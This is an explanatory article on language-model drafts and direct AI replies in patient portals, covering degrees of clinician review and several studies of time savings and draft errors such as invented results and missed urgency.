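# AI replies to patients in medical portals: clinician review and replies sent without it

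## What are AI replies in patient portals, and who checks them?

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients see their medical records and write to their care team. MyChart, from the American software company Epic, is a widely used one. Since 2023, health systems in the United States have used language models (AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and write answers to written requests) to help with patients' portal messages. Usually the model writes an AI draft, and a clinician reads it and can change or discard it before the patient sees anything, a step called prior review. In a newer arrangement, the patient gets a direct reply, which is an AI answer sent without prior review. Such a reply is "unsupervised" in the sense that the patient is the first person to read it, even if someone checks a portion of the answers later.

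### What arrives in the inbox

Portals spread through American hospitals largely because of federal policy. The HITECH Act of 2009 and the incentive program that followed rewarded hospitals for giving patients electronic access to their health information, as *Impact of Health Care Policies on Patient Portal Adoption and Engagement* describes. Patients can now look up test results and medication lists, request prescription refills and write to their clinicians. Messaging has become the most used function, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 366 American studies.

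A patient's message arrives in the clinician inbox, a part of the electronic health record that Epic calls the In Basket. Test results, notes of phone calls, refill requests and documents awaiting a signature arrive there too. The University of Michigan reported in *Study finds family medicine physicians receive highest number of electronic in-basket messages* that 295 primary care physicians received almost 2.2 million inbox messages of all kinds in 2023, or more than 7,000 per physician.

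Patients send messages that range from clerical to urgent, such as requests for refills or new appointment times, questions about flagged test results, and descriptions of symptoms that began the night before. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that more than 30% of patient-initiated messages are administrative. Some portals try to sort messages by type when patients send them. The Ontario hospital in *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* has separate pathways for scheduling and medical questions. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, patients choose the label "Patient Medical Advice Request" themselves when they start a message, according to *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*. These labels are only a rough guide to what a message contains, and Guo and colleagues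 note that some patients use messaging for urgent needs.

Doctors don't always write the replies themselves. At Geisinger, other clinicians and office staff may have access to a physician's messages and can respond to them. *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* summarizes a large study of 2022 and 2023 in which physicians sent only 33% of the messages to patients, while medical assistants and technicians sent 26% and nurses 23%. So "a clinician checks the draft" can refer to people with quite different training.

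Patient-written messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, from 0.99 to 2.50 a year per active patient, according to a June 2026 study in the medical journal *JAMA* that drew on Epic records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 47,000 clinics. (The release from NYU Langone Health, whose researchers led the study, gives a rise from 2.2 to 5.4 a year, but AJMC's report makes clear that those figures count only the patients who sent messages.) Over the same years, office visits rose by 17%, though many people had hoped that messages would replace them, and phone calls fell by only 6%. Michal Mankowski, the study's senior investigator, cautioned in Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds* that the work is descriptive and establishes no cause, but the figures suggest that clinicians now handle messages on top of visits and calls.

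Much of the extra work falls outside clinic hours. *Quantifying the impact of telemedicine and patient medical advice request messages* reports that, among more than 1,700 physicians in New York City, those who received more requests for medical advice did more clinical work after hours, even after the researchers adjusted for how many patients each physician saw. The increase was steeper for specialists than for primary care physicians. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) reports that 772 physicians who cut back on seeing patients had 32.6% fewer visits a year later, relative to colleagues who did not, but their time in the record fell by only 21.2%, and their record time outside scheduled hours rose per visit.

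Payment has not kept up with the work of answering messages. Medicare created billing codes for messages that require medical decisions and more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days, but Guo and colleagues found that few physicians bill for such messages. Tools designed to draft each reply therefore had eager buyers.

### The 2023 comparison and the first drafts

The best-known early evidence came from a public internet forum. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a section of Reddit where verified physicians answer medical questions for free. They could not use real portal messages because ChatGPT did not then comply with American health privacy law. In December 2022 they pasted each question into ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. For each question,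 three health professionals then compared ChatGPT's answer with the physician's without knowing which was which.

The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good in quality and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 22.1% and 4.6% of the physicians' answers. The chatbot's answers were also longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52. Length probably explains part of the gap but not all of it, because the evaluators still preferred the chatbot 62% of the time when the researchers looked only at the longest quarter of physician answers.

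For portals, the study's limitations matter more than its results. The evaluators, who were also co-authors, did not score accuracy separately but were meant to consider it as part of overall quality. No patients judged the answers. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and neither they nor the chatbot had a medical chart to consult. The evaluators' preferences also did not always match their quality scores. In one published example, a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked for advice. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer, but on average they scored the physician's answer higher for quality.

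Later studies support the finding for questions from online forums, but physicians did better on hard questions about drug treatment. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants also rated the chatbot's forum answers higher, though they found more empathy in any answer they believed a physician had written. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* again reports lower ratings for physicians' Reddit replies than for those from the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in nine of ten categories. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals sent in the drug questions and evaluators looked specifically for factual errors. ChatGPT's answers contained them three to eight times as often as physicians' answers.

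Ayers and colleagues recommended studying drafts that clinicians would edit. Eleven days before their paper appeared on April 28, 2023, Microsoft (2023) and Epic announced that UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were starting to use automatic drafts inside Epic's software, through Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Microsoft said it did not intend the service as a substitute for a professional's clinical judgment. Loma Linda University Health in California joined early as one of 51 organizations piloting the tool. Its physicians see the patient's question and the draft together when they open a message, according to Loma Linda University Health's *AI tool will help physicians respond to patients’ emails*.

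### How a model can write a fluent falsehood

A language model writes a reply one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model learned to predict the next piece in training, when its developers adjusted billions of internal numbers until its predictions fitted an enormous body of writing. Further training, often guided by people's ratings of its answers, makes it more likely to produce replies that readers find helpful and polite. In a portal, the text so far includes the patient's message, the health system's instructions and usually some extracts from the medical record.

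Suppose a 61-year-old woman writes: "I started lisinopril two weeks ago and need a refill. My lips were puffy this morning but it's mostly gone. Was my blood test okay?" Lisinopril is a common blood pressure drug, and doctors often check a patient's potassium soon after she starts it. If the extracts that reach the model do not include that result, the model may still write "Your potassium level was normal," without anyone having looked it up, because replies to patients in this position very often contain a sentence like that. The model's basic procedure has no step that checks a finished sentence against the facts.

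Such an invention is usually called a hallucination. Guo and colleagues list hallucinations among the risks documented in studies of AI drafts, along with misreadings of clinical nuance. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the model the right part of the record, or by adding a second program that checks the answer against it, but they have not eliminated it. The false sentence is written in the same calm, grammatical prose as the true ones around it, so the patient has little chance of telling them apart.

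### Four degrees of oversight

The lip swelling in the woman's message is a more serious concern than her blood test. In rare cases lisinopril makes the lips, tongue or throat swell until the patient cannot breathe, and a milder episode may come first. A good reply would tell her to stop taking the tablets, speak to a clinician that day and call an ambulance if the swelling returns. Suppose the model instead writes that her refill is on its way, her blood test was normal and slight puffiness is usually harmless. The advice about her lips is under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than her condition requires. The harm this reply could do depends on when a clinician first sees it.

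**Prior review of every reply.** BJC HealthCare and the Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis use this arrangement. According to WashU, Epic's tool drafts a reply from the message and relevant parts of the record, and a member of the care team "always reviews, edits or discards" it before anything is sent. The clinician can prevent all of the harm that the reply itself might cause, but only if she notices the problem. She can delete the reassurance, look up the potassium, refuse the refill and telephone the patient. Anyone who opens the record can easily check the blood test, but the reviewer has to connect the puffy lips with the drug. Waiting is also a risk. WashU reports that its clinicians answer about 95% of messages within half a day, which is quick for a portal but long enough for the woman to take her next tablet.

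**Direct replies watched live by a clinician.** The patient chats with the model while a clinician follows on another screen and can interrupt. (If the clinician must approve each answer before it is sent, this is prior review with a shorter wait.) The woman may already have read that her lips are nothing to worry about. A watching nurse can correct this within a minute or two, probably before the woman has acted on it, and can stop the refill. But the nurse can't prevent the first impression, and some patients will have closed the app before the correction arrives. Much also depends on staffing, since a nurse can read a single conversation properly but mostly waits for an alarm when she has twenty on her screen.

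**Direct replies with sampled review.** Clinicians read a sample of the replies after patients have received them. PatientGPT and Epic's Emmie are among the systems built to answer patients directly, and sampling such a system's replies takes less clinician time than reviewing them all, but it can miss dangerous mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system sends 10,000 replies a month, one in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, and reviewers read a random 5%. Ten patients get a dangerous reply. The reviewers have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and a 5% chance of seeing this woman's. If they see hers, perhaps days later, they may reach her before the next swelling, but mainly they can change the system so that later patients get better advice. Reviewers are considerably more likely to find dangerous replies if they select by risk, for instance by reading every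 conversation that mentions swelling or chest pain, than if they sample at random.

**Direct action with no routine review.** At this degree the software also acts: it renews the prescription, and the pharmacy fills it. A pilot in Utah covers prescription renewal, an attractive candidate for automation because most renewals are routine. No clinician looks at the woman's case unless she complains, a pharmacist raises a question or she goes to an emergency department. Clinicians can prevent harm only in advance, through the rules they set. They can restrict which drugs the software may renew, or require escalation whenever a message mentions a new symptom, meaning that the system stops answering and passes the patient to a person or to urgent care. However, a rule that searches for the word "swelling" would miss a patient who wrote "puffy."

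A health system could use different degrees of review for different messages. Software could answer refill requests alone, while clinicians review replies about new symptoms before they are sent. But a person or software would first have to sort the messages, and could misclassify one like the woman's, which opens as a refill request and mentions a symptom in the second sentence.

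## How is a draft made and reviewed, and does it save clinicians time?

Epic's drafting tool, Augmented Response Technology, already sorts messages in roughly this way before it drafts a reply. The category affects what the draft contains, but a clinician sees the draft before the patient does, so a wrong category is less dangerous than in a system that answers patients directly.

### From the patient's message to the sent reply

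Suppose the woman with the puffy lips writes to a clinic that uses the tool. Stanford Health Care ran a version of it in 2023, and the University Medical Center Groningen, in the Netherlands, ran one in 2024. In both, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo first sorted each message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Epic chose this weaker model for the sorting because it is cheap to run. The woman's message asks for a refill, mentions a symptom and asks about a blood test, but it can have only one category. "Medications" seems the most likely.

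Each category has its own written instructions, called a prompt. The software sends the prompt, the patient's message and extracts from her chart to a stronger model, which was GPT-4 at both hospitals. At Stanford the extracts were the note from her last clinic visit and a few structured entries, such as her name, age and allergies. At Groningen they included the medication list and future appointments (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*).

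The model has no access to the rest of the chart, which at Stanford included notes from before the last visit. If the woman's tongue had swollen when she took a similar drug years ago, and nobody had entered it as an allergy or repeated it in the latest note, GPT-4 would have drafted its reply without that information. Stanford's software also made no drafts for messages that had an attachment, were not in English or came from a proxy, such as a relative writing for the patient. The model does receive test results at least sometimes, since one Stanford clinician was pleased to find a patient's last three urine results in a draft. Its access to the woman's potassium result may depend on how her message was categorized.

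The Groningen team tested its prompts on at least 20 old messages per category in each round, and revised them over three to six rounds. One early mistake changed "hearing loss" to "no ears." Six physicians then tried the tool for three months in a dummy version of the record. The team also set the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always takes the most likely next piece of text and the same message should produce the same draft. Because of European rules on medical devices, the hospital instructed the model to give no medical advice. That probably made many drafts less useful, since patients who write to a hospital specialist often have a medical question.

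A draft usually arrives in less than a minute. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 55 seconds on one day in January 2024 at UC San Diego Health. If the model takes longer than four minutes, the physician sees the message without a draft. Otherwise the draft appears with the patient's message and two buttons, "Start with Draft," which opens the draft for editing, and "Start Blank Reply." Clinicians in Groningen could not send a draft immediately from that screen.

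At San Diego, the software ended these replies with a line telling the patient that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. The line appeared by default, so it doesn't show how closely the doctor read the draft.

Tai-Seale and colleagues published a few drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. One patient had written about a knee that was better and an elbow that hurt. The 103-word draft opened with a friendly sentence about the knee, raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy for the elbow, and explained where test results would appear in MyChart. The physician kept the friendly sentence and replaced the rest with a shorter answer, saying that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without a fall or similar injury and that an examination should come first.

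Another patient, who had lost weight on a prescription drug, wrote about a change of dose. The draft included an offer to write the new prescription and a promise to check the records for any lab tests that were due. The physician kept the pleasantries about the holiday weekend and a trip to Thailand, but removed the offer, expressed concern about the strength of the dose and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. The physician had already checked the records, and wrote that no tests seemed necessary before the next appointment. Both replies would count as "drafts used", though in each case the doctor still did most of the medical thinking.

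### The early deployments

Researchers have measured at least three things to judge whether drafts help. Turnaround time normally runs from a message's arrival to the reply, and much of it may be waiting. Time spent per message covers only the minutes a clinician spends reading, checking and writing. Felt burden is how tiring clinicians find the work, which researchers measure with questionnaires. These measures can move in different directions. If a doctor answers a 9 p.m. message from home at 9:30 instead of at 8 the next morning, turnaround falls from eleven hours to half an hour, but she spends the same few minutes on the message and loses part of her evening.

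Stanford ran its pilot for five weeks in July and August 2023 and published the results in 2024. The 162 participants were physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. The software had a draft ready for 75% of the replies they sent. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. In primary care, the average was 44% for the eight pharmacists and 15% for physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Across all replies with a draft available, the share that started from the draft works out to about one in seven, which suggests that clinicians with many messages used drafts less often.

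Stanford's clinicians saved no measurable time. They took about 260 seconds per reply in the five weeks before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference easily explained by chance. But the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and scores for work exhaustion fell too. Editing may well be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. However, the drop in workload is large for a tool that most clinicians left unused most of the time. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians answered both surveys, there was no comparison group, and people often report feeling better when their employer gives them something new to try. Some disliked the tool, and one complained of having to read each draft before starting on the patient's request because the draft might be inappropriate.

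UC San Diego's study, from the summer of 2023, has the strongest design of the early studies. Fifty-two primary care physicians volunteered to try drafts from an OpenAI model in Epic's software. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to start at once and 27 to start three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. They counted every reply, whether or not the physician had used the draft, and took their timings from Epic's log of each click.

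With drafts available, reading time per message rose by an estimated 21.8%, and replies grew 17.9% longer. The time from starting a reply to sending it fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. These changes were small in absolute terms. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds in the group that got drafts immediately. It also rose from 25 to 29 seconds in the delayed group during the three weeks before they had any drafts, so the drafts may not account for the whole increase, although the researchers' estimate adjusts for trends that affected all three groups alike. The researchers planned the study to detect a 20% time saving, so it could easily have missed a small one.

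At Groningen, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied what clinicians did with the drafts they opened. Over 16 weeks in the spring of 2024, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies. They started 58% of these from GPT-4's draft, a much higher rate than Stanford's. But by the researchers' measure, only about a quarter of all replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, although the prompts were the same for both.

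In Groningen, a slower start offset the time clinicians saved on writing when they used a draft. Those who kept a good part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank page. But they took 53 seconds to start, compared with 34, presumably because they were reading the draft. Their median total was 153 seconds, compared with 157, which is no real difference. (Medians of the parts do not add up to the median of the whole.) Clinicians who opened the draft and then discarded most of it took 171 seconds. Clinicians chose which messages to answer with a draft, so these groups are not strictly comparable.

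Reading a draft also takes time when no reply follows. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals at NYU Langone Health in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20% during the study. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. A thank-you needs no answer, for instance, and staff may settle other messages by telephone. If the 19.4% refers only to messages that got a reply, as seems likely, then clinicians used about four of every hundred drafts.

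The same study found that turnaround was 6.76% shorter with drafts, which NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts at about 20 seconds per message. That implies a total of about five minutes, so "turnaround" can hardly include the hours that a message may wait unopened and is probably closer to time spent per message. In a passage quoted by the trade publication TechTarget, the researchers also estimated that reviewing a draft adds about 135% to the time spent on a message. They were discussing drafts that clinicians did not intend to use, and they could not tell from the logs how often clinicians read those. Even so, saving 20 seconds on a minority of messages would not offset much of that reading.

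Most later work is consistent with this. Guo and colleagues, whose review includes 35 studies of AI drafts, found that uptake in real clinics was low, clinicians edited nearly every draft, and time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. All outpatient clinicians at WashU and its partner BJC HealthCare now have the tool, and about 70% are satisfied with it, according to early feedback.

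### Columbia's study: faster replies and a slower inbox

In autumn 2026, researchers at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York published a far larger study in *JAMA Network Open*. They analyzed 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025, according to *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026). Columbia introduced Epic's tool across the organization in December 2024, so the data cover 21 months before the change and about six months after it.

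Turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft, but turnaround across all replies was 8.6% longer after Columbia introduced the tool than before. These results seem to conflict, because a tool that speeds up replies would be expected to shorten the average turnaround too.

The 8.6% is the change in average turnaround across all replies, with or without a draft, after the tool was introduced. The 29.5% applies only to replies for which a clinician chose to use a draft. Suppose the average turnaround was 10 hours before the tool arrived, and that clinicians then used drafts for 20% of replies, about the rate at Stanford and NYU. For both of Columbia's percentages to hold, replies with a draft would take about 8.1 hours and all the others about 11.5. There would be too few of the faster replies to make up for the slowdown in the rest.

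The fast replies also don't prove that drafts make clinicians faster, because clinicians choose which messages to answer with a draft. They probably use one when the message is simple and the draft looks right at a glance, and they would have answered many of those messages quickly anyway. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that Columbia's researchers thought the tool helped most with low-level messages that need only a straightforward check.

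An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 40% of messages are easy and take 7 hours to answer, while the other 60% are hard and take 12, for an average of 10. Then all replies slow by 8.6%, to about 7.6 and 13.0 hours, for reasons unrelated to the drafts. Clinicians use drafts for half of the easy messages and none of the hard ones. The drafts save no time, but replies with a draft take 7.6 hours and the rest average 11.7, so drafts appear to cut turnaround by 35%. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing messages of the same type, but two questions about test results can differ greatly in difficulty. Clinicians who adopt the tool may also have answered promptly before they had it.

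Why the average rose is less clear. Columbia's researchers pointed to the mental effort of having to review and perhaps correct each draft, which may have put some clinicians off using the tool. That is plausible, but the extra reading alone can't explain much of the increase if turnaround runs to hours. An 8.6% increase on 10 hours is more than 50 minutes, and a draft takes under a minute to read. The drafts would have to slow replies indirectly, for instance by making the inbox so tiresome that clinicians put it off. Other things changed in those years too, and patients were sending more messages. Yesil writes that simply making the tool available "led to longer delays," but an observational study at one hospital can't establish that.

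The tool did not meaningfully reduce after-hours work either. The share of replies sent after hours changed by 0.61 percentage points overall, which could be due to chance. When clinicians used a draft, that share fell by 3.67 points for questions about test results that arrived during the day, but rose by 4.52 points for messages that arrived outside clinic hours.

TechTarget suggests that a ready-made draft makes it easier for doctors to break their own rules about when to stop work. A doctor who would once have left an evening message until morning now sees a reply that looks nearly finished and sends it from home. This shortens her turnaround time, so some of the 29.5% may come from evening work. The researchers advised caution about all the after-hours results, which changed when they defined working hours differently. The figures also count replies rather than minutes, and the study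 did not measure burnout.

### Why careful review is under pressure

Drafts can reduce typing, but someone still has to read and check them. In the woman's case, a careful reviewer opens her test results to see whether the potassium was normal, checks when she started lisinopril and stops to think about her lips. A well-written draft doesn't make these steps faster. Replying may even take longer than starting from a blank page, because the draft can contain claims the reviewer would not have made and now has to check. In TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden*, Dartmouth computer scientist Sarah Preum warned against leaving doctors to play "AI janitor." *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, while scheduling edits took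 the most time in total because they were frequent.

The obvious way for a clinician to save a lot of time with drafts is therefore to read them less carefully. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians dealt with up to 20 messages a day and spent 50 minutes in the inbox. Twenty replies at Groningen's 153 seconds each would take a similar time, about 51 minutes. If a clinician skimmed each message and draft and pressed send after 30 seconds, she would need only 10 minutes, which would save her about 40 minutes a day, more than any improvement in typing speed could.

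A clinician who skims the drafts would also get time back for herself. AJMC reports that the researchers who studied message volumes in *JAMA* in 2026 want health systems to schedule and pay for inbox time, because clinicians otherwise do the work after hours and unpaid. Skimming has no downside for her on the many days when the drafts are fine. If a draft is wrong, the patient bears most of the harm, and she may never learn of it.

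Health systems are unlikely to notice from the figures they usually collect that reviewers have started skimming drafts. Skimming shortens turnaround and raises the share of drafts used, so a clinic where nobody checks the drafts could appear to have the best results. To detect skimming, a health system would have to look at the content of the replies, for instance by counting how often reviewers open the chart before sending a draft that mentions a test result.

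There are better ways to shorten review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* calls for more targeted use of the tool, and a health system could begin by not drafting replies to messages that need none. Software could also show the reviewer the exact test result behind each sentence, so that checking the woman's potassium takes two seconds instead of thirty. The reviewer would still have to read the message and think about it. That is now the slowest step left, so a manager who bought the tool to save time is tempted to skip it for refills and appointment times.

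## How often are the drafts wrong, and in what ways?

What a patient loses when a reviewer skips that step depends on what is wrong with the draft.

### The kinds of fault

A draft can contain a false statement. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India who edited answers for cataract patients found fasting instructions that suited general anesthesia but not local anesthesia. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, mention a draft that advised a patient to fast before a PSA test, although this blood test for monitoring prostate cancer requires no fasting.

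A draft can also sound sensible but ignore a fact in the patient's chart. In one of Cao and colleagues' prostate cancer cases, three systems recommended a PSA test every six months, which was wrong for that patient. Someone who read only the message and the draft would probably not have noticed the error.

An omitted warning is harder to spot, because every sentence in the draft may be true. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) includes a reply in which a clinician tells a patient who felt weak to call 911 if the symptoms suddenly get worse or the patient faints. A draft without that instruction would look complete. Wrong urgency is a related fault, in which the draft mentions the symptom but recommends the wrong speed of response, as in the invented reply that called the woman's puffy lips usually harmless.

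Some drafts offer a diagnosis, test or treatment that the patient doesn't need, or doesn't need yet. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, describe a draft that agreed to a patient's request for a specific blood test when a doctor should first have found out more. Often the draft lacks a follow-up question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

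The wrong tone is usually less dangerous. The Indian doctors found the answers textbook-like and much too long. Lee and colleagues saw a draft that ignored a patient's account of long-standing distress. They also found drafts that answered the wrong question. When one patient wrote about donating a kidney, the draft gave information about donating blood.

### Ohio State's count of 201 drafts

Lee and colleagues counted such faults at Ohio State University's medical center, which piloted Epic's tool, then running on GPT-3.5, from September 2023 to April 2024. Staff revised the prompts over four or five rounds, and two primary care physicians judged 201 drafts from the last rounds. They found only strengths in 26% of the drafts, only faults in 27% and both in the rest.

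The physicians found faults in the information itself in 89 drafts, or 44%. Most often, the draft did not address what the patient needed to know. Others contained mistaken assumptions about how the clinic worked, such as who handles a request. At least one reviewer marked the information as wrong in 21 drafts, about one in ten. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers did not have the patients' charts and assumed any chart details in a draft were correct.

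Drafts replying to clerical messages, which included requests about medications and test results, were no better than the others. Information faults appeared in 53% of them, compared with 40% of drafts replying to general messages. Clerical replies often depend on local procedures, which the model had no information about. So a health system can't assume that drafts are safest for messages that look routine.

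The one-in-ten figure comes from messages that staff chose for their variety and complexity, so it is not the rate in an ordinary inbox. The pilot also used GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced, and the model had no access to clinic notes. Two of the pilot's six physicians left early, and all four who remained voted against adopting the tool.

### The Mass General Brigham study

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) described a 2023 study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston of how much harm uncorrected drafts could do. GPT-4 wrote 100 short scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question about symptoms. An oncologist corrected the scenarios for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions themselves and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each physician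 handled 26 cases, for 156 assessments in all, so some drafts had two assessors.

The physician judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). The risk usually came from drafts that misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the situation was, and less often from errors of medical knowledge. According to the hospital group, Mass General Brigham, the physicians considered 58.3% of the drafts good enough to send without editing.

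These figures are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is an old model, no real patient wrote the questions, and cancer patients' symptoms are urgent more often than those in a typical portal message. The count also includes only the dangers that the assessing physicians recognized. But a model that does well on tests of medical knowledge can still fail to tell a patient to come in that day.

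The study's other main finding is that the physicians' edited replies resembled GPT-4's drafts in content much more than they resembled the replies physicians wrote unaided. The drafts averaged 169 words, the edited versions 160 and the unaided replies 34. Agreement between physicians also rose, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 without drafts to 0.52 with them, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

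The physicians may simply have kept material they liked, since GPT-4's drafts contained more education, more self-care advice and more plans for what to do if things got worse than the physicians' own replies. But the drafts were also less likely to tell patients to come in for an evaluation, urgently or otherwise. Chen and colleagues suspected automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Their study can't show whether the physicians were biased or reasonably agreed with the drafts, though other researchers have since tested physicians with drafts that contained deliberate errors.

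### The Dartmouth study: drafts compared with clinicians' replies

Seegmiller and colleagues, at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, studied how closely a draft matches what a clinician would have written, and presented the work in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They started with 146,000 messages from 10,105 patients to their primary care clinicians, each paired with its reply. They used about 144,000 of these pairs to train models, and scored drafts for only 700 messages. The hospital did not allow AI drafts for live messages, so no clinician edited the drafts while answering real patients.

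The 700 messages came in three sets. For 300 real messages, the researchers used the replies that clinicians had sent. For another 300, they paid experienced nurses to write the replies the nurses would give if they had unlimited time. The last 100 messages were partly synthetic so that the researchers could publish them, and a primary care doctor wrote ideal replies to them.

Six models wrote drafts. Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3 are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and they answered all 700 messages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS are larger, and for privacy reasons they received only the 100 partly synthetic messages.

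To score a draft, software split the clinician's reply into sentences and looked for matching content in the draft. For example, "Have you eaten anything out of the ordinary for you?" matched a question about a recent change of diet because the clinician would not need to rewrite it. The software then counted how many sentences a clinician would have to add and how many to delete.

Suppose the clinician's reply has five sentences and the draft has ten, of which two match. The draft covers 2/5 of what she wanted (recall, 0.40), and 2/10 of the draft is usable (precision, 0.20). The researchers combined the two in a score called F1, the harmonic mean:

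F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.20 × 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.27

That is close to the best result in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 after the researchers added a list of themes to its instructions.

A draft can score low without being wrong, because two competent clinicians can answer the same message quite differently. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the "draft" for another, it scored only 0.24. For the patient who felt weak, one clinician asked about blood pressure and dizziness, and the other asked about fever and bowel symptoms.

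The comparison by theme is more useful for identifying faults. The researchers worked with primary care doctors and nurses to define eight themes that a reply might contain, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and plans for what to do if the patient gets worse. A second program labeled every sentence by theme. The table shows how often six of the themes appeared, averaged over the three sets of messages. The model figures come from the three small models.

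| Replies that contained | Clinicians | Models without adaptation | Models adapted with TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical assessment, such as a possible diagnosis or an explanation of a result | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A treatment, test or other medical plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A plan in case the patient gets worse | 22% | 18% | 25% |
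| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |

Drafts from models without adaptation included assessments and plans far more often than clinicians' replies did, and almost never included questions. A clinician who doesn't yet know enough to advise a patient will often ask a question, but these drafts usually gave an explanation and a plan instead. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that this could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. The labeling program was less accurate on assessments and plans than on most other themes, but the difference between the models and clinicians is too large for labeling errors to explain much of it.

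The result for questions is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because only 5% of the replies that clinicians had actually sent contained a question about symptoms. The average rises to 36% because the paid experts wrote under ideal conditions, on a form with a separate box for each theme. The drafts therefore fell far short of an ideal reply, but were closer to a hurried real one. They still contained more assessments and plans than clinicians' real replies, which included them 38% and 27% of the time, respectively.

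The simplest of several ways the researchers tried to improve the drafts was to list the eight themes in the instructions. On the 100 public messages, this raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score for matching the clinician on whether to ask about symptoms from 0.49 to 0.87 (1 is a perfect match). Training the small models on the 144,000 real conversations reduced the surplus assessments and plans but did not produce more questions, presumably because the real replies contained so few.

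TADPOLE, the team's own method, starts from the small models trained in that way. A larger model takes one of their drafts and writes two new versions, one with more content on a given theme and one with that content removed. The team then trained the small models on 8,000 of these pairs, 1,000 for each theme, to favor the version with more content. The adapted models asked questions much more often and offered far fewer assessments (see table).

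The paper gives the overall gain as 33% over models without adaptation, but this is a relative gain from a low base. Average F1 scores rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on the nurses' set and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the public one. (Dartmouth's release reports that the team applied TADPOLE to six models, but according to the paper it was the three small ones.)

The release also warns that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would need to write a reply, and some press reports repeated this as a finding. But the study estimated editing from the text alone, without timing anyone, and Dartmouth lists the time doctors spend as a subject for future work.

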